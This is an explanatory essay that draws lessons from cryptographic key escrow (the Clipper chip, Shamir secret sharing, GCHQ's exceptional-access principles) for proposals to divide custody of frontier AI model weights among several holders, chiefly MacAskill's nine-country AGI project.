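# Lessons from cryptographic key escrow for multi-party custody of frontier model weights

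## What key escrow was and what it means to hold model weights jointly

Key escrow is an arrangement in which a third party holds a copy of a decryption key, or parts of one, and hands it over only under stated conditions. The best-known case is the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones that the US government announced in 1993. Two custodians would each hold part of every chip's key, and police with a wiretap order could collect both parts. Clipper failed, and so did the schemes that followed later in the decade. Some AI policy researchers now propose something similar for the weights of the most capable AI models. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Several custodians would hold them so that no company or state could use them alone.

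### Encryption, keys and escrow

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a large number, can make it readable again. Clipper phones encrypted calls with keys of 80 bits (binary digits). That allows about 1.2 × 10²⁴ different keys, far too many for anyone in the 1990s to try one by one. Good encryption therefore makes data useless to a thief who copies it, but also to an owner who loses the key and to police who record a suspect's call. Eleven specialists in cryptography and computer security put the problem that encryption poses for secret wiretaps at the core of the debate in their critique, *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1998).

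Escrow is much older than computing. A house buyer may leave the purchase money with a lawyer, who passes it to the seller once the deed changes hands. The *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), the specification for Clipper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used the word in this dictionary sense, in which a third person hands something over "only upon the fulfillment of a condition". Two "escrow agents" each held one of the two components of a device's key, to be released only on proof of legal authority to tap that device.

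Every arrangement of this kind has custodians, shares, and a threshold. A custodian is a person or body that holds a key, a share of a key, or a part of a model; Clipper's escrow agents were custodians. A share is one piece of a divided secret. The threshold is the number of shares needed to recover or use the secret, which for Clipper was two out of two.

By 1998 "key recovery" had become the usual term for systems, often run by companies, that let someone other than the user obtain the key or the readable text. Abelson and colleagues declined to distinguish it from escrow. All the systems that governments wanted let a third party read encrypted data without the user's knowledge, and all depended on a very sensitive secret that somebody had to protect for years. The wider term "lawful access", or "exceptional access", covers any ability of the authorities to read encrypted data under legal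 authorization, whether or not a custodian holds keys.

### Model weights

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots starts as a structure filled with arbitrary numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers, using huge amounts of text and other data, until the model's outputs become useful. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability at a given time, take up terabytes of storage.

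*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) singled out the weights because they are the product of everything a developer has spent on computing, data and research. It cited estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. A thief who takes the weights avoids the expense of developing the model but still needs computers to run it and knowledge of its architecture (the layout the weights fit into), though RAND noted that the weights themselves might reveal the architecture.

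A thief who steals model weights takes a copy, and returning it would not undo the theft, because there is no way to know how many further copies the thief has made. While a model runs only on the developer's own machines, the developer can refuse a request, record who asked for what, and close an account, but it can do none of this for a copy running elsewhere. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of models whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, describes the same problem after deliberate release. Nobody can recall the weights, and users can get around the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning (further training on examples of their choice) or jailbreaking (wording a request so that the safeguards fail). RAND counted at least one leak, and perhaps a second, of a model that ranked among the best at the time, and pointed to a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early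 2024.

A model leak is alarming only if the model could seriously help someone break into computer systems or develop a biological weapon, and most models could not. Governments have begun to act on this risk. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that in June 2026 OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the request of the Trump administration, which was vetting AI products for cybersecurity risks. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of the company's strongest cybersecurity model.

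Limits on customers do little good if someone steals the weights, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's defenses appear to have gaps. Security reviews put both companies at or just below level three on RAND's five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026), which relayed a Financial Times story of December 4. As Faisal explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), a laboratory at level three can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government.

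Model weights are relatively easy to guard because a company can keep them on a small number of secured servers. The techniques behind a model are much harder to protect because they sit in code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. According to the same report, better techniques halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. People denied access to one set of weights may therefore be able to train an equally capable model later, at lower cost. Custody of the weights delays them, and the length of the delay depends on how fast they progress.

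Under multi-party custody, nobody can unlock or use the weights unless several separate custodians agree. Key escrow gave an outsider a way to read data that otherwise only the user could read, while multi-party custody removes the developer's sole control over the weights. Both depend on dividing a secret among people who may not trust one another, which cryptographers have known how to do since the 1970s.

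### How to divide a secret

A good way to split a key among custodians is to give each one a number that looks random and is useless alone. Simply cutting the key in half is a poor method, because a custodian with half of an 80-bit key has only the other 40 bits to guess. That leaves about a trillion possibilities, few enough for a computer to search.

Suppose the secret is 5 and all arithmetic is "modulo 11", which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, as a clock does with 12. Whoever divides the secret picks a random number from 0 to 10, say 9, for the first custodian. The second custodian gets the secret minus that number, 5 − 9 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. To recover the secret, the custodians add 9 and 7 to get 16, which is 5 modulo 11. Neither custodian learns anything about the secret from one share, because every secret from 0 to 10 remains possible, depending on the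 other share. Computers do this with bits instead of numbers from 0 to 10. NIST's standard accordingly required each of Clipper's two components to be at least 80 bits long, the full length of the key that encrypted a call.

A two-way split like this is fragile because the secret can't be recovered if either custodian loses their share or refuses to produce it. Spare copies of the shares would help with loss, but each copy could also be stolen.

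The cryptographer Adi Shamir solved this problem in a two-page paper, *How to Share a Secret* (1979). The paper begins with a puzzle from a mathematics textbook, in which eleven scientists want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, each group of five needs a different lock that it cannot open, so the cabinet would need 462 locks and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution uses a curve on a graph instead of padlocks.

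The simplest version needs two shares out of three, and there the curve is a straight line. Let the secret again be 5, and make it the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Then choose a slope at random, say 2. The line is

y = 5 + 2x (modulo 11)

and each custodian receives one point on it. At x = 1 the height is 7. At x = 2 it is 9. At x = 3 it is 11, which is 0 modulo 11. The three shares are therefore (1, 7), (2, 9) and (3, 0).

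Any two custodians can recover the secret, because two points determine a line. The holders of (1, 7) and (2, 9) see the height rise by 2 in one step, so the slope is 2, and going back one step from 7 gives the secret, 5. The holders of (2, 9) and (3, 0) see a change of −9, which is 2 modulo 11, and going back two steps from 9 also gives 5. The holders of (1, 7) and (3, 0) see a change of −7, which is 4 modulo 11, over two steps, so the slope is again 2 and the secret is 5.

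A custodian acting alone cannot rule out any possible secret. The holder of (1, 7) knows only one point, and exactly one line connects it to each possible secret. Secrets of 0, 4 and 10, for example, would give slopes of 7, 3 and 8. Whoever drew the line chose the slope at random, so all eleven secrets remain equally likely. This requires modular arithmetic, because with ordinary whole numbers and an upward slope, the holder of (1, 7) could tell that the secret was less than 7. Shamir used a prime modulus larger than both the secret and the number of shares, because division then always has exactly one answer and the points always determine the curve.

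Higher thresholds need curves with more bends. A threshold of three uses a parabola, which three points fix, and a threshold of six uses a curve whose highest power of x is the fifth. The same proof applies, because with one share too few, exactly one curve fits each possible secret. Faster computers do not weaken this guarantee, since the shares do not contain the missing information. George Blakley published a different threshold scheme in the same year, which Shamir judged somewhat less efficient.

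Several properties of Shamir's scheme matter for custody. With nine shares and a threshold of five, the custodians can lose four shares and still recover the secret, while a thief who steals four learns nothing about it. The custodians can also replace their shares without changing the secret, by drawing a new curve through the same starting height. In the small example, a new slope of 8 gives the shares (1, 2), (2, 10) and (3, 7). A thief who combines the old share (1, 7) with the new share (2, 10) gets 4, which is not the secret, so shares stolen before and after a replacement can't be combined to recover it. Some custodians can also hold more shares than others. Shamir imagined a company in which any three executives could sign a check together, while the president, with three shares, could sign alone.

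Shamir thought the scheme ideal for groups of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", but saw that giving every member a veto could paralyze the group. The threshold sets how many members it takes to act or to block. For example, if nine custodians hold one share each and six shares are required, any six can act and any four can block. The scheme does not determine which six will agree, or whether they should.

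A share in Shamir's scheme is about as long as the secret, so dividing terabytes of weights directly would leave each custodian with terabytes to store. Encrypting the weights and dividing only the key avoids this, and protecting encryption keys was the first use Shamir gave for the scheme. A divided key can protect weights at rest, meaning in storage. But weights in use, meaning loaded to run or train the model, must be whole and readable on an ordinary computer, just as Shamir's check-signing machine had to assemble a temporary copy of the full key for every signature.

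### From Clipper to joint custody of weights

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced Clipper on April 16, 1993 as a voluntary program, and NIST published the standard in February 1994. By 1996 the government had turned from Clipper to key recovery. Over the next two years, as Abelson and colleagues recorded, it offered easier export terms to companies that promised to build recovery into their products. Around 2000 it loosened the export rules for strong encryption generally, which removed most of that leverage, and the debate subsided. It resumed in 2014, when Apple and Google moved to encrypt phones by default in a way they could not undo for the police. NIST withdrew the Clipper standard as obsolete in October 2015. In 2025 the press reported a British order requiring Apple to maintain access to its users' encrypted cloud data. Proposals for joint custody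 of weights are more recent. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes that the founding countries of an international AI project each hold part of the encrypted weights. A footnote in the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests using Shamir's method for this.

In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering, and advised caution about using encryption as a model for governing AI. Vermeer also found that nonphysical things are far harder to govern than physical ones, and keys and weights are both nonphysical. That comparison covered the governance of generative AI as a whole, whereas the narrower question about custody is what the escrow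 record shows about asking several custodians to guard something dangerous.

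## The case for dividing control of weights among several holders

Most protections for model weights aim to keep outsiders away from them. People who want to divide control among several holders also worry about the rightful owner, whether a company or a government. William MacAskill's plan for an international AI project, which the research organisation Forethought published in January 2026, grew out of this worry.

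### The danger of a single owner

The plan concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which MacAskill defines as AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people can, and more cheaply. A ruler normally depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate, but the owner of an AGI would depend on them much less. MacAskill expects AGI to lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. He wants no single country to control it, because that country could become a world dictatorship.

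MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies for two reasons. First, each member would fear domination by the others and so would insist on checks and balances. Second, few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so the leader with the median view in a group is much less likely to want dictatorship than a single leader picked at random.

Some invented figures illustrate the second reason. Suppose each of nine leaders has a 10% chance of wanting to abuse the model, independently of the others. If abuse required six of the nine, the chance that enough of them would want it is less than one in 15,000, compared with one in ten for a single leader in sole charge. The benefit shrinks if the leaders' choices are linked, for instance because one powerful country can bribe or threaten several of them.

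Governments outside the US have recent grounds for wanting a say in who controls model weights. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations commentary *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The department cited national security without specifying the concern. The order addressed access to the models, not ownership of the weights, but it covered citizens of allied countries as well as rivals.

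Anthropic has written about governments using AI for permanent military superiority or for "incredibly deep repression of their own people". In its 2026 position on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), it supported this point by citing Vice President Vance's warning about authoritarian regimes. MacAskill's custody rule is unusual in treating the US, a democracy and the project's likely leader, as the member that most needs restraint.

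### Nine founders and a divided key

The founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and four countries essential to making advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. MacAskill concedes that this leaves out most of the world's population. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build its models, and members would agree not to train frontier models outside it.

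If it is technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders to agree. The stated purpose is "to guard against defection by the US". MacAskill gives the example of the US government taking full control of the data centers once AGI exists. The project would separately use very strong conventional security to prevent theft by non-members.

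A divided key can't stop every seizure, because the weights of a running model are already decrypted. A government that took over the data center while the model was running could take them without anyone else's share of the key. As further safeguards, the plan would put half of the computing power outside the US and give the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches for the data centers. If any leader could use a switch alone, any one of the nine countries could stop the project.

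MacAskill suspected that the US would not accept this. In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026), a discussion-forum edition of the plan, MacAskill described a gentler variant suggested by the researcher Lukas Finnveden. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the project's AI chips and could destroy its own chips if it thought others were breaking the agreement. If the US government seized the project, it would risk losing its partners' chips but would keep its own.

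Persuading the US to join would take both rewards and threats. The other founders could share the cost, contribute researchers and guarantee the supply of chips. They could also threaten to withhold chips and chipmaking machines, or to sell them to China instead. Forethought's edition acknowledges that many of these threats are far from likely today. MacAskill expects that to change if governments come to believe that AGI is close, since any country without a share in it would risk losing all its power.

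### Who could unlock the model

Two-thirds of nine is six, so any six founders could decrypt the weights, and any four could prevent it by refusing or by losing their shares. This is fairly robust on paper, because if each founder independently had a 10% chance of refusing or having lost its share, the chance of four or more failing would be under 1%. The US would be one of nine founders, so it could neither unlock the weights nor block the others by itself. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 could decrypt the weights without the US.

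A country's voting power would instead depend on its equity in the project. The US would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which have agreed not to train frontier models. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, though companies would have no vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the US could make them alone. Major decisions, including when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. The other countries together would have at most 48%, so the US could veto any major decision.

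MacAskill borrowed this structure from Intelsat, the organisation that the US and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes its voting rules. The US began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%, which guaranteed it a veto. Fourteen kinds of important decision required the US and a further 12.5% of the votes, so the US needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days of disagreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it.

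Intelsat is good evidence that the US will sometimes accept limits on its votes, but weaker evidence that it would accept a divided key. COMSAT, a private company the US government had set up, managed the satellite system for the first 15 years, and the allies' influence came from voting rules. MacAskill's plan would also give the allies a physical means of stopping the US.

That addition creates a conflict between the key rule and the voting rule. Suppose six founders want to deploy a model and the US votes against it. The motion fails, but the six still have enough key shares to decrypt the weights, and they could run the model on computers outside the US. The US, in turn, can carry an ordinary vote alone, but if the approved work requires the weights, it cannot start until five other founders help decrypt them. The rules conflict because the plan counts founders for decryption and equity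 for voting. The mathematics doesn't require this, since the US could hold extra key shares.

The plan also contains two versions of the rule for major decisions. The main proposal requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, while the draft treaty in its appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. The difference matters if companies buy most of the equity on sale, because their equity carries no votes. If they bought all 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the US would hold 52/77 of them, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. Under the draft treaty, the US could then pass any major decision alone, and the main remaining checks would be the divided key and the kill switches.

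| Action | What it takes | Could the US do it alone? | Could the others do it without the US? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypt the weights | 6 of 9 founders | No | Yes |
| Block decryption | 4 of 9 founders | No | Yes |
| Pass an ordinary decision | More than half of the votes | Yes | No |
| Pass a major decision (main proposal) | Two-thirds of the votes and 6 of 9 founders | No | No |
| Pass a major decision (draft treaty) | Two-thirds of the votes | Only if companies hold at least 22 of the 23 points of equity on sale | No |

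MacAskill presented all this as unfinished work that was "almost certainly off-base in the specifics", and only tentatively thought an international project desirable. Such a project would be a very unusual way to govern a technology, and bureaucracy could lead to bad decisions. It might also concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would, since it aims at a monopoly on AGI.

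### Consent and two-person rules

*Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stricter arrangement, in which a model is divided among several parties and each use needs the consent of all of them. A majority could not then overrule a holder who objected. But a single refusal would stop the model, whereas under MacAskill's rule it could still be used despite three refusals.

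Developers already apply this idea on a small scale to their own staff. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) requires an employee who needs access to model weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. An attacker who takes over one employee's account should therefore not be able to reach the weights with it. Partners that host Anthropic's models must have equivalent controls, including an approval step for model deployments.

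Two-person rules are common in organizations that handle secrets. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tightened its rule after Edward Snowden, a contractor with authorized access, leaked its files in 2013. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reported that the agency began requiring two authorized people to approve high-risk tasks and decisions about sensitive data, and that it also monitored staff for abnormal behavior. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) described an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI, which researchers saw as a reason to tighten limits on employees' access.

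Anthropic does not rely on its two-person rule to stop a determined insider. The security standard behind the rule covers "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people with no access to the systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it, and these are the people whose requests the second person reviews. The rule makes it harder for them to act alone, but Anthropic did not claim that it would stop two colleagues working together, or one who deceives the other.

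Both people also work for the same company, so if its management or its government wanted to misuse the model, the approver would be under the same orders as the person asking. MacAskill's founders, by contrast, answer to nine different governments.

### One well-defended holder

The main objection to dividing control is that it adds complexity when good security would be enough. RAND's recommendations tend to support this view, since they advise developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to reduce the number of people with access. Spreading a project over nine countries does the opposite, and MacAskill lists weaker information security, due to the larger number of actors, as one drawback of an international project. Dividing the key makes the stored file harder to steal, but each additional data center that runs the model gives spies more staff, suppliers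 and buildings to target.

RAND's five security levels describe what a single holder would need. Level one keeps out hobbyists and untargeted attacks by stronger groups. Level five is meant to stop the most capable intelligence services, which can put more than a thousand people on one operation, according to AI Frontiers. Such a service might hack the developer's network, recruit its employees and tamper with its hardware, all at once and over several years. Protection at this level would probably involve keeping the computers in a fortified data center with no connection to the outside world and checking every component for hidden flaws.

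Such security would also be hard on staff. Background checks can take months or years, and by one measure nearly half of the top AI researchers are originally from China, which could make many checks impossible to complete. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, warned that engineers would leave for startups rather than live in isolation. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, replied that level five applies only to the small groups who work directly with a frontier model's weights, because most laboratory work does not require reading them. Nevo added that a project would need level five only if it had to withstand the top-priority operations of a highly capable state such as China.

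No developer has reached that level yet. Anthropic objected to the security reviews that placed it at or just below level three, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to the company's internal systems. But Faisal notes that Anthropic itself said in an August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It added that no frontier developer met the necessary standard.

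The companies are trying to close the gap. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the November 30 announcement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended).

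Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which makes such large files slow to steal. If the limit were one megabyte per second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take 23 days, and the company might notice in time. Anthropic called its first limits preliminary, but it expects that such limits will eventually make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who has broken into much of its system.

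All of these measures protect the owner from other people. If Anthropic reached level five tomorrow, it would still control its model, and the US government could still give it orders. Supporters of a single holder must therefore find some other way to restrain that holder. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments and audits, place outside evaluators inside the companies, and limit the speed of development. An evaluator with an employee's access can see misuse and report it, but only someone who holds a necessary share can stop anyone from unlocking the weights. Evaluators do have the advantage that a careless or hostile one cannot shut down the model by losing a key.

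Neither approach deals with people who misuse a model without taking its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside firms had exploited a flaw to get an access key, which let them use models for purposes outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that nobody took any weights and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about the access to Mythos. Dividing the key to the weights would have made no difference, because the company was running the model for its own staff and customers at the time.

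Using a model can also expose part of it through its answers. In distillation, someone trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one from its outputs, and OpenAI has suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek did this with an OpenAI model. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. By contrast, after decades of trial and error, cryptographers know that a computer can use an encryption key 100 million times without revealing it. A custodian who votes to unlock a model for public use therefore takes a risk that a custodian of an encryption key does not face.

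### If the weights spread anyway

A more basic objection is that nobody can keep capable models scarce for long, whether one party holds the weights or nine. Muffett, in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, compares such models to Unix, cryptography, and copied music and films, which their owners or governments tried and failed to control. AT&T owned the Unix operating system and let universities have the source code (the human-readable program) only under severe legal restrictions, but researchers largely ignored these and passed copies around. The restrictions lasted from about 1975 to 1995, when Linux, a system with freely available code that worked like Unix, became a credible replacement. Most commercial versions of Unix then died out. Muffett expects protecting weights to become less important in the same way, and thinks those who share their work most openly will win.

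By Muffett's own account, Linux, rather than the copying, ended Unix's dominance, and it arrived about 20 years after the restrictions began. The equivalent for AI would be a rival that trains an equally good model and releases it. Custody can only gain time until then, and the amount depends on how far the freely available models lag behind.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to measure the gap in cybersecurity skills between open-weight models and closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. On 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran simulated attacks on company networks, the best documented of which had 32 steps and would take a human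 expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

AISI treated the network simulations as the weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The lag in cybersecurity seems fairly typical. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data on general capabilities, put the lag at four to eight months.

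When progress is uneven, a lag measured in months can be misleading, because open-weight developers can stay a few months behind while the gap in ability grows. The models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. In July, AISI and its US counterpart tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. It set a new high for open-weight models by beating GLM-5.2, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported. But it still performed "significantly below" the newest frontier models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

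In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries, five of MacAskill's nine founders, warned that AI was accelerating cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that nobody could now restrict powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, opposes a US ban on open-weight models, arguing that Chinese ones would then take over the market, and wants the US government to pay American companies to develop safer ones.

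A delay of a few months still has some use. AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems before attackers have anything as good. This justifies guarding the weights but not dividing them, since one competent holder could provide the same delay.

MacAskill's plan also restricts training, so it does not rely on custody alone to limit the spread of capable models. Members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a threshold the project could change. Other countries would have to respect the same limit or lose all AI-related trade with members. The plan encourages China to join, but if China refused and accepted the loss of trade, its companies could go on releasing models. China could also secretly train a model for its armed forces, which nine custodians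 of a different model could not prevent. Anthropic suggested that this possibility might be the most dangerous of all.

The case for dividing control therefore depends heavily on how much a lead of a few months is worth. MacAskill envisions an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors and, for example, algorithms become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. A country that seized the leading model could then pull far ahead before anyone caught up, and a group of custodians able to impose even a short pause would be extremely valuable. If progress is slower, rivals will have comparable models within months, and a country gains much less by seizing one set of weights. MacAskill has moved toward the slower view since first writing the plan. In a footnote to the forum edition, MacAskill reports growing more hesitant about an international project, and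 lists among the reasons a milder intelligence explosion and the prospect that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment.

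## The case for access under government authority

MacAskill wants custodians who can refuse a government, but the officials who promoted Clipper wanted custodians who would reliably cooperate when the government had legal authority for a wiretap. They also believed this arrangement would protect Americans from illegal wiretaps better than the existing telephone system did.

### Why the FBI wanted readable calls

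If two suspects encrypt their calls, the police can still get a court order and tap the line, but they will hear only noise. The FBI feared that criminals could use encryption to escape any search of their conversations, even when a judge had found good grounds for one. Alan McDonald of the FBI argued that encryption "creates no legal rights under our Constitution". The Fourth Amendment prohibits only unreasonable searches, and in McDonald's view a new technology did not change that.

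Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, collected the FBI's arguments in a report of February 1994. Blasingame (1994), in *D.Denning Reply*, forwarded the report to the cypherpunks, a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts, complaining that Denning seemed to want a police state. According to Denning, American courts granted 7,467 orders for electronic surveillance from 1982 to 1991, or about 750 a year. By the end of 1991, these orders had led to 35,851 arrests, nearly five per order, and 19,259 convictions. Almost two-thirds of the orders concerned drugs. James Kallstrom, a former head of the FBI's engineering section, estimated that investigators used wiretaps in more than 90% of terrorism cases. In one, the FBI stopped a Chicago street gang working for Libya from shooting down an airliner.

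Arrest figures alone can't show that police needed wiretaps, since they might have caught the same people in other ways. Denning answered that the law already required officers to show that other methods had failed, would probably fail, or were too dangerous.

There was much less evidence that encryption was defeating wiretaps. Denning conceded that there were no "dead bodies" yet, though Kallstrom predicted a "horror show" if unreadable phones became common. Denning's example of an investigation hampered by encryption was a child pornography case in which the suspects had encrypted computer files. Clipper was designed for telephone calls, so it would not have helped. Denning also defended a companion proposal that would have required phone companies to keep their digital networks tappable. Mike Godwin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, pointed out that she had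 not named a single investigation or prosecution that failed because of the new networks.

Denning had a good reason not to wait for such cases. In *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology, Environment, and Aviation*, Denning (1994) told Congress in May that if escrow failed to keep the keys safe, the government could destroy them and leave users with strong encryption. But adding escrow after millions of people had bought phones without it would be extremely difficult.

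### Two custodians and a court order

Most phone calls in 1993 had no encryption, so anyone who could connect to the line could listen. An officer who listened without a warrant faced legal penalties but no technical obstacle. Denning argued that Clipper would provide "far greater protection against illegal wiretaps" than these calls had.

The chip encrypted each call with a session key for that conversation. It also sent a copy of the session key with the call, encrypted under a second key unique to the chip. An officer who tapped the line illegally would record both the call and the encrypted session key but could not decrypt either.

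To read intercepted communications, an officer needed the unique key of the chip that had encrypted them. The officer had to satisfy both escrow agents that the wiretap was legal, normally by showing a court order. Each agent held one component of the key, and two of its employees had to act together to retrieve it. A corrupt release of the whole key would therefore require at least four people in two organizations. A special decryption device combined the components, recorded its activity, and deleted the key when the wiretap ended.

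This protection was weaker once the agents had released a key. The chip's key could open every call from that phone, including calls that the police had recorded illegally before the order began or after it expired. Some critics wanted the agents to release only session keys, each of which would open a single conversation. Denning replied that a tapped line could carry hundreds of calls a day, and that asking the agents about each one would jeopardize investigations. The agents could prevent the first improper use of a key, but after a proper release they had to rely on someone, such as an auditor checking the records, to notice later misuse. Custodians who unlock a model's weights for one approved purpose face the same difficulty.

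Denning's comparison with unencrypted phones was reasonable for most Americans, but not for people who could buy encryption without escrow. In late 1992 AT&T had announced a $1,200 telephone encryption device that gave the police no access. On the day the government announced Clipper, AT&T said it would use the new chip instead, and the government ordered several thousand of the modified devices. The White House (1993) directed the Attorney General to pay for such purchases from a fund of forfeited assets. Someone who would have bought AT&T's original device got less protection against government access under Clipper.

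The White House presented the chip as a compromise. It did not propose to ban other encryption, and it promised that the police would gain no new legal powers. But it did not accept that every American was "entitled to an unbreakable commercial encryption product", and it left open whether it would restrict stronger products if the voluntary approach failed.

Criminals could avoid the Clipper chip because it was voluntary. Denning and the FBI hoped that few manufacturers would make an encrypted phone unless they saw a large legal market for it, and that government orders would help Clipper dominate that market. Because both callers need compatible devices, criminals would then find it inconvenient to use anything else. The scheme would therefore do little for the police unless most buyers chose it.

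The government kept Clipper's encryption method secret, since publishing it would have let manufacturers copy the method and leave out the escrow. Instead it invited five outside experts, including Denning, to examine the chip. They found no significant risk that anyone could break the encryption by a shortcut. Clipper's keys were 24 bits longer than those of the existing standard, DES, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying every key. The experts estimated that if the cost of computing halved every year and a half, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for breaking Clipper this way to cost as little as breaking DES did then.

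Denning summarized the argument to a magazine in 1995, saying it was a "much safer bet" to build the ability to eavesdrop into the system and then govern its use with laws and procedural checks. Elon University has preserved the remark in a collection of early predictions about the internet.

### GCHQ and the silent participant

By 2018 the argument had moved to messaging services with end-to-end encryption, in which only the participants' devices hold the keys and the company carrying the messages cannot read them. Two senior officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, tried to restart the discussion. Levy and Robinson (2018), in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*, called a global key escrow system under government control "catastrophically dumb" for such services. They still wanted access, on six principles:

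1. The authorities should seek access only when they have a legitimate need, legal authorization, and no less intrusive way to proceed.
2. Investigators must adapt their methods as technology changes.
3. They can't expect access every time, even with a legitimate need.
4. Access should be targeted, and an employee of the company should help carry out every request.
5. A method of access should not fundamentally change how far users have to trust the company.
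6. The public should know how the system works and how much the authorities use it.

These principles gave the company the role that Clipper had given the escrow agents. Under British law, a government minister and an independent judge must both approve the use of the most intrusive powers. Levy and Robinson expected the company to confirm that this approval existed, but not to judge the details of the case.

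Levy and Robinson described one possible method, adding a silent participant to a chat or call. A messaging company usually runs the directory that tells each phone which people and devices are in a conversation. The company could add the police and suppress the notification that normally announces a newcomer. The suspect's phone would then encrypt messages to the police as well as to the intended recipients. Levy and Robinson compared this to the crocodile clips that police once attached to telephone lines, and noted that many early digital exchanges had used their conference-call feature for wiretaps.

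Supporters of government access also argued against the main alternative, which is for the police to hack a suspect's phone. Regular hacking requires the government to keep a stock of unrepaired software flaws, while the public wants it to report them so that companies can fix them. It would also encourage a market in which anyone with enough money could buy such flaws.

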